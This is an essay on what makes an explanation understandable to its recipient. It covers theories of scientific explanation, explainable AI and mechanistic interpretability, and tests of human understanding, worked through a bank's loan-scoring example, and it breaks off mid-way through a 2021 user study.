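# What makes an explanation understandable to the person receiving it

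## The parts of an explanation

An explanation is an account that one party gives another to make something understandable, such as why a bridge fell, how a vaccine works or why a bank turned down a loan. Philosophers have argued since the Pre-Socratics about what makes an account explanatory. Psychologists study what people do with the explanations they get, and over the last decade a sizeable branch of computer science has tried to produce explanations of AI systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that people explain many kinds of things, including what a term means, how to bake a pie and why they made a decision. The classic philosophical theories cover only part of that range, roughly explanations of why things happen.

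The word "explanation" can mean an activity or its result. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on methods for explaining AI, describes the activity as selecting and assembling information, and the result as what answers somebody's question. The activity has four parts. The explainer is the person or system that gives the explanation. The recipient, called the "explainee" in much of the literature, is the person the explanation is for. The explanandum is the thing that needs explaining, and the explanans is whatever the explainer offers to explain it.

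*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) popularized the Latin terms "explanandum" and "explanans". It used "explanandum" only for the sentence describing a phenomenon, never for the phenomenon itself. *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) used the word for either. The looser use rarely causes problems, but the strict one is useful because a single event can be described in many ways, and an explanans that suits one description may not suit another.

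### A refused loan

A bank uses a small model to decide on loans. For each applicant the model computes

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt} + \text{years in the current job}$$

with income and debt in tens of thousands, and it approves the loan at a score of 5 or more. Ada earns 40,000, owes 20,000 and has spent one year in her job. Her score is 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, and the bank refuses her.

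In an explanation of a refusal, the refusal is the explanandum, the thing to be explained. Many true statements could serve as the explanans, the part that explains it, and which one a sensible explainer picks depends on who wants to know.

Ada wants the money, so most of what she needs to know is that she is two points short and could close the gap by earning another 10,000, staying in her job two more years, or paying off about 6,700 of her debt. She may also want grounds for contesting the decision. She probably has no use for an account of how the bank arrived at a weight of 3 for debt.

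The clerk worries instead that a typing error may have caused the refusal. If Ada owes 10,000 and someone typed 20,000, her true score is 6 and she should have the loan. So the clerk needs to see how much each input contributed to the score (income added 8, debt subtracted 6 and the job added 1) to know which entry to check first.

For the engineer who maintains the model, Ada's refusal is one output among thousands, and the engineer wants to know whether the rule is any good. For example, an applicant with Ada's income, debts of 50,000 and twelve years with the same employer scores 8 − 15 + 12 = 5 and gets the loan. To find out whether the bank wants to make that loan, the engineer needs the whole formula, the records of past borrowers used to set the weights, and some measure of how often the model errs.

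Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles in such cases: creators of a system, operators who use it, executors who make the decision, decision-subjects who are affected by it, data-subjects whose records trained the model, and examiners who audit it. In one of their scenarios, a loan application, customer-facing staff are the operators and the applicant is the decision-subject. The parties' aims can conflict. An applicant would like to know how to get a better risk score, but a lender may fear that an applicant who knows this will game the system. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that role labels conflate what a person knows with what that person needs. We can't tell from Ada's role, for example, whether she is a statistician.

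### Derivation from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions for an adequate explanans (the statements that do the explaining) don't mention the person receiving it. In one of their examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops a little before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms up and expands considerably more than the glass. Hempel and Oppenheim find two kinds of statement in this account. Some describe antecedent conditions, such as the glass tube, the mercury that partly fills it and the hot water. Others state general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together these statements entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

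With C for the conditions, L for the laws and E for the explanandum, the pattern is

$$\frac{C_1, C_2, \ldots, C_k \qquad L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_r}{E}$$

where everything above the line is the explanans. Hempel and Oppenheim lay down four requirements:

- E must follow logically from the explanans.
- The explanans must contain general laws, and the derivation must actually need them.
- The explanans must have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could test it.
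- The sentences in the explanans must be true.

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". In this model, explanation and prediction differ only in whether they come after or before the event, so anyone who had known the premises in time could have predicted it. By that standard, many everyday explanations are incomplete. For example, people say that a car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

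Ada's case fits the pattern. The conditions are her income, her debt and her year in the job. Together with the formula and the threshold, they imply the refusal. The bank's rule serves as the law in the derivation, although it isn't a law of nature, since the bank could change it.

Michael Scriven thought that not every explanation needs a law. In his example, a man's knee hits a desk and tips over an inkwell. Saying that the knock caused the spill seems to explain it without mentioning a law. Hempel replied that the word "caused" tacitly claims some regularity linking knocks to spills. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Scientific Explanation*, questions this reply. Many people who accept the explanation have no notion of a law of nature or a valid deduction, so it is hard to see how a derivation they know nothing about could supply their understanding.

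The better-known trouble runs the other way: some derivations meet all four requirements and explain nothing. Take a flagpole of height *h* with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow has length

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

and a 10-metre pole with the sun at 30 degrees casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres. That explains the length of the shadow. But the equation also works in reverse. From a shadow of 17.3 metres, the same angle and the same law of optics, one can derive that the pole is 10 metres tall, and the shadow plainly does not explain the pole's height. (Somebody ordered a 10-metre pole.) *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* credits Sylvain Bromberger, in 1966, with the asymmetry and counts its wide acceptance among the reasons why causal accounts of explanation gained ground.

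The bank's formula also gives an applicant's debt if we know their score and the other inputs. With a score of 3, an income of 4 and one year in the job, Ada's debt must be 2, but nobody would say that her score is the reason she owes 20,000.

Irrelevant premises cause a similar problem. Wesley Salmon's example is John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them gets pregnant, so it follows that Jones will not, but the pills are not the reason.

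In causal accounts, the part of an explanation that does the explaining (the explanans) has to cite what the thing being explained (the explanandum) depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes one version, in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first could change the second. For example, making a pole taller lengthens its shadow, but changing the shadow doesn't alter the pole. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, in the same encyclopedia, follows mechanistic accounts from the 1990s onwards. These accounts explain an outcome by the organised parts that produce it and how those parts interact.

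### From a formula to a network

The bank's formula is close to the smallest possible neural network. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, usually changes the sum in some simple way, such as replacing a negative value with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are the same for every applicant. The values that the units compute for a particular applicant are called activations, and the weights and activations together make up the network's internals. In the bank's model, the weights are 2, −3 and 1, and the only activation for Ada is 3.

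In a network of any size, training sets the weights, using a procedure called gradient descent that repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the errors on a set of examples. The bank could have found its three weights by training too, and they would still be readable because each belongs to a named quantity. A network is harder to read because the units in its middle layers have no names and make the inputs interact. Suppose one of them computes income − 3 × debt + years and replaces negative results with zero. For Ada the sum is −1, so the unit outputs 0. At a debt of 3 the output would also be 0, and at a debt of 1 it would be 2. Under the bank's formula, 10,000 of debt lowers every applicant's score by three points. In a network with units like this one, the effect of that debt depends on everything else in the applicant's file, and a large network has billions of weights.

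Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, argue that scientists who know all of a network's parameters still do not understand its dynamics, because they cannot easily match the activity of the units to features that people recognise in the data. They contrast this with a small decision tree, a branching series of tests that a person can follow from top to bottom. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that a single unit often responds to several kinds of feature and so has no one clear meaning. These difficulties remain even though researchers can observe networks in unusual detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, liken the researcher to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will.

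Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that develops methods for explaining AI systems or their outputs to people. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) dates the field's consolidation as a formal enterprise to a 2016 programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Much of the work is "post hoc", meaning that researchers study how an already trained model's outputs vary with its inputs. One such method, LIME, fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single case. If the bank replaced its formula with a network, LIME might well give Ada something like 2 × income − 3 × debt + years, which would hold for applicants much like her but could be badly wrong for the man with twelve years in his job. Beisbart and Räz note that such methods do not show how the model works, and cite a warning by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that the results are often unreliable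 and can mislead.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), a study based on interviews with organisations, found that engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations of single outputs. These staff used the explanations to audit models before release, and the explanations seldom reached people who, like Ada, had to live with the decisions.

Mechanistic interpretability starts from a model's internals. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish it from earlier methods such as LIME, which were developed to explain why a model made one particular decision, because it aims to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems. Its practitioners break a network into components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test the hypothesis. The mechanisms they find can be strange. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that had learned modular addition,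 the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers worked this out only after the network had learned it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it concerns the network itself, refers to real entities inside it, yields testable predictions and traces a causal chain step by step. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), states that statistical correlations or general laws cannot replace the causal chain, so this definition matches the view of Hempel's critics.

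Researchers in this area don't agree on terminology. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) places mechanistic interpretability within explainable AI (XAI), other authors distinguish "explainable" from "interpretable", and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* criticizes the inconsistent use of both words. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) describes mechanistic work as still largely aimed at developers, such as the engineer at the bank.

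### Describing, explaining, being understood

Rival theories of explanation agree that a set of claims can be true and well supported but still "merely descriptive". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a field guide to birds, which accurately describes what a species looks like but doesn't explain why it looks that way. Ada's file is also merely descriptive: income 4, debt 2, one year, score 3, refused. Every entry is correct, but someone who has never seen the formula can't tell whether the debt hurt her or helped. With the formula and the threshold added, the entries begin to explain the refusal.

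Tomsett and colleagues distinguish between an "explanation", the information a system provides about the cause of its output, and an "interpretation", the understanding that someone gains from that information. The clerk can read the formula to Ada correctly, and Ada may still leave the bank not knowing whether paying off her credit card would help.

A true reason can also mislead the recipient. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, imagines an applicant, P, whom an AI system rejects for a loan. The stated reason is that P's employment contract is too short. This is true, but the system learned from biased records and would have rejected P for P's ethnicity anyway. The explanation gives P good reason to negotiate a longer contract, but P still won't get the loan.

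## What it is to understand, and whether an explanation must be understood

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard devised an example in which a family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief correctly tells him that the wiring was faulty. The boy believes the chief and has good reason to trust him, so he seems to know why the house burned down. But Pritchard thinks the boy still doesn't *understand* why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

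Ada is in much the same position if the clerk tells her she lost the loan because of her debt, but she can't say how much smaller the debt would have to be. Philosophers disagree about what she and the boy are missing, and some think the boy isn't missing much.

### Knowledge of causes

One answer, which goes back at least to Aristotle, is that people understand why something happened when they know its cause. Peter Lipton wrote that this takes no "superknowledge", only more knowledge of the ordinary kind, about causes. Grimm defends this answer in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, but he thinks most philosophers have spelled it out badly by assuming that someone knows the cause of p when they know a proposition of the form "p because of q". By that standard, the boy understands why the fire happened as soon as the chief tells him the cause, which is why Pritchard rejects the whole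 approach.

Grimm starts his repair with an example from arithmetic. Suppose a calculator shows that 207 + 86 = 293 and you accept the result on trust. You now know a necessary truth, but you haven't seen that the sum could not have been different. Adding "and necessarily so" wouldn't help, since you could take that on trust too. Grimm thinks "because" works the same way. The boy can simply accept what the chief says, or he can see that, other things being equal, the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. If he sees this, he has grasped how the effect depends on the cause, and Grimm credits him with some understanding.

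The chief understands much more. Grimm compares the two of them to himself and a chemist chopping onions. He understands why his eyes water (it's the onions, not the time of day), while the chemist could also name the sulphur compounds responsible and predict which other vegetables would have the same effect. Grimm argues that if only the chemist understood, we could just as well demand basic physics too, and then hardly anyone would understand anything.

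Bradford Skow has a stricter standard for understanding. In his view, a person can know that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid and still not understand why, because they have no idea how acid reddens the paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) notes that opinions differ about such cases. The disagreement seems to be mostly about where on a scale the word "understand" begins to apply, since nobody denies that the chief can do things with his knowledge that the boy cannot.

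Grimm also uses "cause" broadly, for dependence of any kind. St Francis was a good man because he was benevolent, but his benevolence didn't bring about his goodness the way a spark starts a fire. Ada's score depends on her debt through arithmetic, so her case also requires the wider sense.

### The abilities on Hills's list

Alison Hills, who came to the subject from ethics, gives the example of someone who is told by a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. A friend then asks about fish, or about animals that live in better conditions, and the person cannot answer. If the authority is right, this person knows why eating meat is wrong, but Hills denies that they understand why. In her account, someone who understands why p, where q is the reason, has the relationship between p and q under their control and can do six things with it. The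 table applies these to Ada and the bank's rule (2 × income − 3 × debt + years in the job, with a loan granted at a score of 5 or more).

| Ability | In Ada's case |
|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation of why p | Ada follows the clerk as he works out 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 and compares the result with 5. |
| Explain why p in her own words | She tells her sister that her debts ate up most of the points from her income and left her two short. |
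| Conclude that p from the information that q | From the rule and the figures in her file, she works out that the bank will refuse her. |
| Conclude that p′ from q′, in a similar case | She predicts a refusal for a friend who earns 50,000, owes 30,000 and has two years in the job (10 − 9 + 2 = 3). |
| Give the right explanation, q, when told that p | Starting from the refusal, she traces it to her score and not to the clerk's mood. |
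| Give the right explanation, q′, when told that p′ | She hears that the bank turned down a colleague who has no debts, earns 20,000 and has only just started work. She puts it down to his low income and lack of service (4 − 0 + 0 = 4). |

If Ada had only memorised the clerk's words, she could repeat them to her sister but could say nothing about the friend or the colleague. The list also shows how narrow an explanandum can be. Ada could have all six abilities for her own refusal and still not know why the bank takes off three points for every 10,000 of debt, which needs a separate explanation.

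Hills thinks these abilities go beyond knowledge, and argues from a case about Napoleon. A reader of a good history book works out that Napoleon was a great general, can explain why, and can do the same for Wellington. A trusted teacher, who has an irrational dislike of Napoleon, then tells the reader that Napoleon was not a great general. The reader ignores the teacher. Hills judges that the reader still understands why Napoleon was great but no longer knows why, because ignoring a source that seems reliable undermines the justification that knowledge requires. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, doesn't share this intuition, and notes that Hills herself admits that "you understand why p but you do not know why p" sounds wrong.

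Emily Sullivan objects that plain knowledge also requires abilities. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, a driver must be able to tell when it isn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding is nothing more than knowing a correct explanation. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills's list is too narrow because it excludes what people learn from first-hand experience. This omission is more serious in ethics than in lending.

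Whether the abilities are a kind of knowledge makes little difference to someone judging an explanation. Grimm, who says they are, expects a person who understands to be able to answer what James Woodward calls "What if things were different?" questions, and Hills expects the same. The boy who can only repeat the chief's sentence lacks understanding by either account.

Whether an explainer can pass on understanding matters more. A person can pass on a train's arrival time just by stating it. Hills doubts that understanding can be passed on this way, because it consists of abilities, and nobody acquires an ability just by hearing about it. Grimm replies that someone who arrives late and says "traffic" seems to pass on understanding immediately, although the listener must already know a good deal about roads. Both would agree that understanding depends partly on what happens in the recipient's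 head, which the explainer can't control. So it would be odd if the chief's words became an explanation only when the boy understood them.

### Explanations without an audience

Hempel deliberately left the recipient out of his conditions for explanation. He granted that an answer may clear up somebody's puzzlement, but he thought this had no bearing on its scientific merit. He compared explanations to mathematical proofs. A proof may convince one person and baffle another, but its validity doesn't depend on the reader. Bad explanations can also give people a rich sense of understanding, as they often do for believers in conspiracy theories, to use the encyclopedia's example.

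This argument is weaker than it looks. Michael Friedman replied that knowledge is also partly psychological, since knowing something requires believing it, yet few people conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. Henk de Regt later distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, and Hempel's examples count only against the feeling. A conspiracy theorist may feel that he understands, but he will do badly on Hills's list because he will get the changed cases wrong.

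A different reason for leaving out the recipient is that explanations may not be statements at all. Wesley Salmon distinguished "epistemic" accounts, which treat an explanation as something like an argument, from "ontic" ones, which locate it in the world. In his own ontic account, explaining an event means showing how it fits into the world's causal structure. In Carl Craver's blunter version, the explanation of the fire is the wiring fault itself, together with what it set off, and it would have existed even if the chief had never investigated. Explanations in this sense can't be right or wrong, or good or bad. "They just are," Craver writes. He calls written accounts of them "explanatory texts".

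English allows this use, as Nyrup and Robinson (2022) point out in *Explanatory pragmatism*, using Craver's own distinctions. People say that a cold explains a sore throat, that germ theory explains infections, and that a doctor explains how a vaccine works. The subject of the verb is first a fact, then a theory, then a person, and philosophers disagree about which use is basic. Craver chooses the fact, which has an awkward result for AI. If the causes of an output are its explanation, then every network has been explained since it was first switched on. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) remark in *What is Interpretability?* that people who call for explainable AI are not asking for that. That is surely right, since Ada, for example, doesn't doubt that her refusal had causes.

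Explanations could also be texts that no human reads. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, is looking for a formal definition of an explanation of a network's behaviour. A computer should be able to find and check such explanations, whether or not anyone can follow them. The center's researchers have described an informal measure that adds the bits needed to specify an explanation to the surprise that remains after it. Suppose a network refuses all 20 applicants in some group. If each answer were a coin toss, the chance of this would be about one in a million (1 in 2^20), or 20 bits of surprise. An explanation in terms of the weights that takes 8 bits to specify and makes the refusals certain reduces the total to 8 bits. A monitoring program might then use the explanation to flag any output produced in some other way.

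The explanations in the Center's project can be better or worse, so the project avoids the problem with Craver's view. It also suggests that a standard for explanations need not mention human understanding, at least when a program will use them. Ada would still need someone to translate these explanations into terms she understands.

### Explaining as something people do

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Peter Achinstein takes the doctor's kind of explaining as basic and treats explaining as an act. Someone explains a thing by saying or writing words with the intention of making it understandable, and does so by letting the recipient know the correct answer to some question. The same words can be used for different acts. "You owe 20,000" explains the refusal when the clerk says it to clear up Ada's confusion, but it is a reproach when her father says it. Bas van Fraassen's theory, in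 which context determines what someone is asking with a why-question, is also pragmatic.

For Achinstein, explaining aims at understanding but can fail to produce it. The explainer must intend the recipient to understand, so the chief did explain the fire to the boy, even if the boy understood it no better afterwards.

Erasmus and colleagues quote De Regt's criterion that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory and is empirically adequate and consistent. A theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". By this test the bank's rule is intelligible to the clerk, who can tell without calculating that more debt lowers a score and that long service can make up for it. Nobody could do this for a large network by looking through its weights.

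What counts as intelligible also changes over time. In the seventeenth century, according to de Regt, people generally found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact. After Newton's theory of gravitation succeeded, action at a distance became the model of intelligibility. De Regt thinks that calling either standard the correct one would misrepresent the history. But his criterion concerns the people who work with a theory, so it leaves open what the clerk owes Ada.

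Nyrup and Robinson define explainability relative to an audience and a purpose. On their definition, an explainer can explain a phenomenon to an audience in a given context to the extent that the explainer can give the audience the information it needs to draw the inferences about the phenomenon that serve the purposes at issue. Whether a system is explainable therefore depends on who the explanation is for and what they need it for. In their example, Mo says that he understands his fridge, meaning that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks down, he says that he doesn't understand it, because the purpose is now to repair it.

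Nyrup and Robinson find the same pattern in hospitals. One team that built a tool for detecting sepsis learned that clinicians weren't interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, since the treatment would be the same. The clinicians wanted to know what data the tool used, how the team had validated it and which decisions it was for. Nyrup and Robinson's main case is a model that predicts whether patients at a military hospital in Beijing will regain consciousness after a brain injury. It was 88 per cent accurate on patients outside its training data. The model is a linear function of nine inputs, such as the patient's age and the activity of particular brain areas, and neuroscientists already think in those terms. Nyrup and Robinson therefore judge it highly explainable to researchers who want to build on the results. They don't extend that judgement to a doctor deciding about life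 support, who needs to draw different inferences.

By this definition, the refusal could be explainable to Ada for the purpose of getting a loan next year but not for the purpose of contesting the decision. The purposes are set by whoever is discussing the explanation, who may not be Ada. A regulator could insist that she be able to contest the decision even if she cares only about the money.

A definition this flexible may count too much as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson discuss a hard case adapted from an old objection to van Fraassen. An AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma. The relatives believe in astrology, and the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. By this definition, a clinician who tells them about the position of the stars has given them a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this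 result, but they reply that in nearly every real conversation people also want the story to be true, and astrology fails that purpose. A critic can add that it is paternalistic, and possibly manipulative, to give relatives nothing but a comforting story. Nyrup and Robinson see it as an advantage that the argument is then openly about ethics.

That is a fair reply about the relatives, but it gives a good deal of power to whoever chooses the purpose. A bank might decide that its explanations are meant to calm customers, and a soothing falsehood could then serve very well. Under this definition, Ada's lawyer can't object that the falsehood is not an explanation, only that the bank chose the wrong purpose. Hempel avoids this problem because he required the explanans to be true, whatever its purpose.

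Nyrup and Robinson don't require the recipient to actually understand an explanation either. They judge it by what it would do "under the right circumstances", with a recipient who pays attention and makes an effort. If Ada throws the bank's letter away unread, the letter may still be a good explanation. So neither the pragmatists nor Hempel hold that an explanation fails to be one whenever somebody doesn't understand it. They disagree about whether the idea of an explanation makes sense without a possible recipient.

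### Explanation first, interpretation afterwards

Erasmus and colleagues try to keep Hempel's side of this and still say something useful about understanding. Their main claim is that complexity cannot stop an explanation from being an explanation. In a derivation in Hempel's style, laws L and facts E entail an outcome x. If we replace L with a longer list of laws, L₁ to Lₙ, that jointly entail L, x still follows, so the longer derivation is still an explanation, though fewer people will be able to follow it. They argue similarly that adding parts to a mechanism makes it more complicated but leaves it a mechanism.

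Their example is a network that sorts mammograms by breast density. It has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 images. In clinical use it agreed with expert assessments 90 per cent of the time across four categories. To explain why it put one image in the "dense" category, one would list every weight and connection in the network, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable category. The list is an explanation by Hempel's standard because the classification follows from it, but it would be useless to a radiologist.

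In their terms, the radiologist lacks an *interpretation*. Interpreting means turning an explanation that someone finds hard into one that is easier to understand. One way is to explain less. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can replace |x| with x, which is simpler and, for those inputs, exactly right. Erasmus and colleagues call this a local interpretation because it covers a subset of what the original covered. Another way is to approximate the network with a simpler function, as LIME does.

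The bank can do the first of these for Ada. Her income and her year in the job contribute 8 + 1 = 9 points, so for her, and for anyone else with the same income and service, the rule shrinks to

$$\text{score} = 9 - 3 \times \text{debt}$$

which is enough for her to work out how much debt she must pay off. Nothing in this is false, and it leaves out only applicants she didn't ask about.

On this account, people must be able to explain something to understand it, but being able to explain it doesn't mean they understand it. The supposed trade-off between an AI system's accuracy and its explainability is actually a trade-off between accuracy and understanding.

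Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the thesis is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone knows what that was, as Craver holds. But Erasmus and colleagues say they mean explanatory texts, and Páez thinks the thesis is then false, because it is not always possible to write a true one for a deep network. His arguments for this vary in quality.

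The weakest argument concerns the hidden layers. Páez claims that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different settings of the weights would predict equally well. He cites a textbook definition by which a model is "identifiable" if enough training data would rule out all settings but one. Deep networks fail that condition, but it concerns only what can be inferred from the data. The bank's engineer doesn't have to infer the weights, because the engineer can open the file that contains them. Páez's point holds for an outsider who sees only the model's outputs, and in that position Ada can't check what the bank tells her.

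He also argues that nobody can make sense of the weights in terms of the original inputs, since the effect of each input depends on all the others. That is true of most networks, but Erasmus and colleagues agree, and it is why they want interpretation. It can't also be a reason to deny that there is something to interpret.

Páez's objection about laws is stronger. Hempel wanted laws of general form and ruled out summaries of a finite set of particular facts, and Páez says a list of one network's weights is such a summary. This may conflict with his comparison, earlier in the same chapter, of trained models to laws of nature on the ground that they cover infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. The bank's rule likewise covers people who have never applied. Still, he is right that something is missing, because a valid derivation from true premises may explain nothing, as the flagpole showed.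 Erasmus and colleagues concede that their account might inherit such problems, but they don't adopt the repair that Woodward offers. They need to show that the derivation explains, and their argument from Hempel's model shows only that complexity doesn't spoil it.

Their argument from mechanisms is stronger. Páez objects that a network is a piece of mathematics, so talk of its nodes sending signals is only an analogy. But an engineer can change a network while it is running. If setting one unit's activation to zero changes the output, then the output depended on that unit, in Woodward and Grimm's sense of dependence. A text that traces such dependences explains the output, however long the text is. So the thesis holds for anyone with access to the internals, provided it rests on dependence and not on derivation alone.

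Páez would rather drop the word "explanation". He proposes "understandable AI", with understanding measured by how well people can use, repair or improve a system. He thinks it hardly matters whether the aids that help them do this count as explanations. He also thinks the aids needn't be strictly true of the system, but that is a separate dispute about accuracy.

The definition of "explanation" matters when somebody is owed one. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. By Erasmus and colleagues' standard, a bank that printed out every weight in its network would have fully explained its decision to Ada, and would owe her an interpretation only if "satisfactory" means satisfactory to her. By Nyrup and Robinson's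 standard, the bank would not yet have explained anything to her, because she could do nothing with the printout.

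## How to tell whether someone has understood

To check whether Ada has understood why the bank refused her, an examiner has to give her something to do and judge by the result. The easiest option is to ask her to rate her own understanding. She gives better evidence by restating the explanation, predicting the bank's decisions about other applicants, saying how a decision would change if the applicant's file changed, or using what she has learned in a new task. People can do any of these successfully without understanding, but it generally gets harder towards the end of the list.

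### Self-ratings

Ratings are popular because they are easy to collect. A participant reads a sentence such as "I understand how the model works" and marks a number. But people may interpret the sentence differently. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, people may report that they understand a device because they can operate it. Ada might give herself 6 out of 7 because she knows how to fill in the application form.

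People also overrate their understanding when the question is clearly about mechanisms. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002, in experiments described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. They first taught participants to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote out the causal steps, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The overestimate was weaker for national capitals, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't fully explain it.

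Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, also found the illusion in second and fourth graders. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. Rozenblit and Keil attribute the illusion partly to names, since someone who can name a bicycle's pedals, chain and gears tends to assume that they know how these work together. It is also hard to say what a complete explanation of a bicycle would contain, whereas people know at once whether they can name the capital of France. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI.

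Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that ratings also fall after people explain an unrelated phenomenon. Someone who has just failed to explain a zipper may then rate their understanding of toilets lower too, without having found any particular gap in it. The second rating is probably more realistic than the first, but it partly reflects how humble the person happens to feel.

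People's ratings of explanations have similar problems. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, asked participants how satisfying they found explanations of psychological phenomena. The good explanations gave a reason for the phenomenon, and the bad ones only restated it. Each kind came with and without neuroscience that added nothing to the logic. For Ada, a bad explanation with irrelevant technical detail would be "the units in the model's decision layer classified your file as a refusal", which tells her only that the model refused her.

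According to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, the first of the original study's three experiments had 81 novices. Participants preferred the good explanations to the bad ones, so their ratings had some value. But those without advanced training also found explanations more satisfying when they contained irrelevant neuroscience, and this effect was strongest for the bad explanations. In a follow-up with 322 participants, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found that people were also more satisfied with longer explanations. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features that people find satisfying, including labels that name the thing they want explained without explaining it.

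The philosopher J. D. Trout argues that the sense of understanding is no sign that an explanation is true, because biases such as hindsight and overconfidence can produce it for false explanations too. One reply is that the feeling still drives people to look for causes, even if they sometimes find the wrong ones. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compared this feeling to sexual pleasure, which drives people to reproduce even though sex doesn't always lead to a child.

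Trout and Gopnik can both be right, since a feeling may keep people searching without telling them when they have found the truth. But people who feel they understand also tend to stop asking. If a circular explanation satisfies Ada, she won't ask the clerk about her debt. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may suffer from the illusion as well as laypeople. It often does little harm in everyday life, where, according to *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003), people get by with sketchy frameworks and a sense of which other people know the details. That works for zippers but helps little with a neural network whose details nobody understands.

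### Restating the explanation

Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to write an explanation, so an examiner should learn more from a written explanation than from a rating. If Ada says that her debt lowered her score by six points and left her two short, she has at least connected the debt to the refusal correctly. But she may only be repeating the clerk. Hills's list of abilities requires an explanation in the person's own words, but this is a weak safeguard, because Ada could replace "debt" with "borrowings" without knowing what either does to her score.

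Asking people to restate an explanation can also fail those who do understand it. An experienced clerk might spot a suspicious entry at a glance but struggle to say what was wrong with it. Someone also has to mark the restatement, and Weisberg and colleagues' results suggest that a non-expert could be too generous to an answer full of technical vocabulary.

### Predicting outputs

In a forward simulation test, participants see a new input and predict the system's output. For example, an examiner could ask Ada about someone who earns 30,000, owes 10,000 and has been in their job for three years. The score is 6 − 3 + 3 = 6, so the bank grants the loan. Ada's prediction is either right or wrong, so the examiner doesn't need to judge her prose.

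Someone can score well at predicting a model's decisions without understanding how it works. If a bank's model refuses 90 per cent of applicants, a person who always predicts a refusal will be right 90 per cent of the time. Someone who is good at judging borrowers will often agree with an accurate model, and someone who has memorised a table of inputs and outputs can recall the answer. A poor score isn't conclusive either, because someone who knows the rule may make a mistake in the arithmetic.

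In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) combined ratings, restating and prediction in one procedure. Participants played private lenders on a website where an AI system predicted each borrower's risk of default. The system, a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees, used seven facts about each borrower. A method called SHAP explained each prediction by dividing its difference from the average risk of 32 per cent among those facts. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

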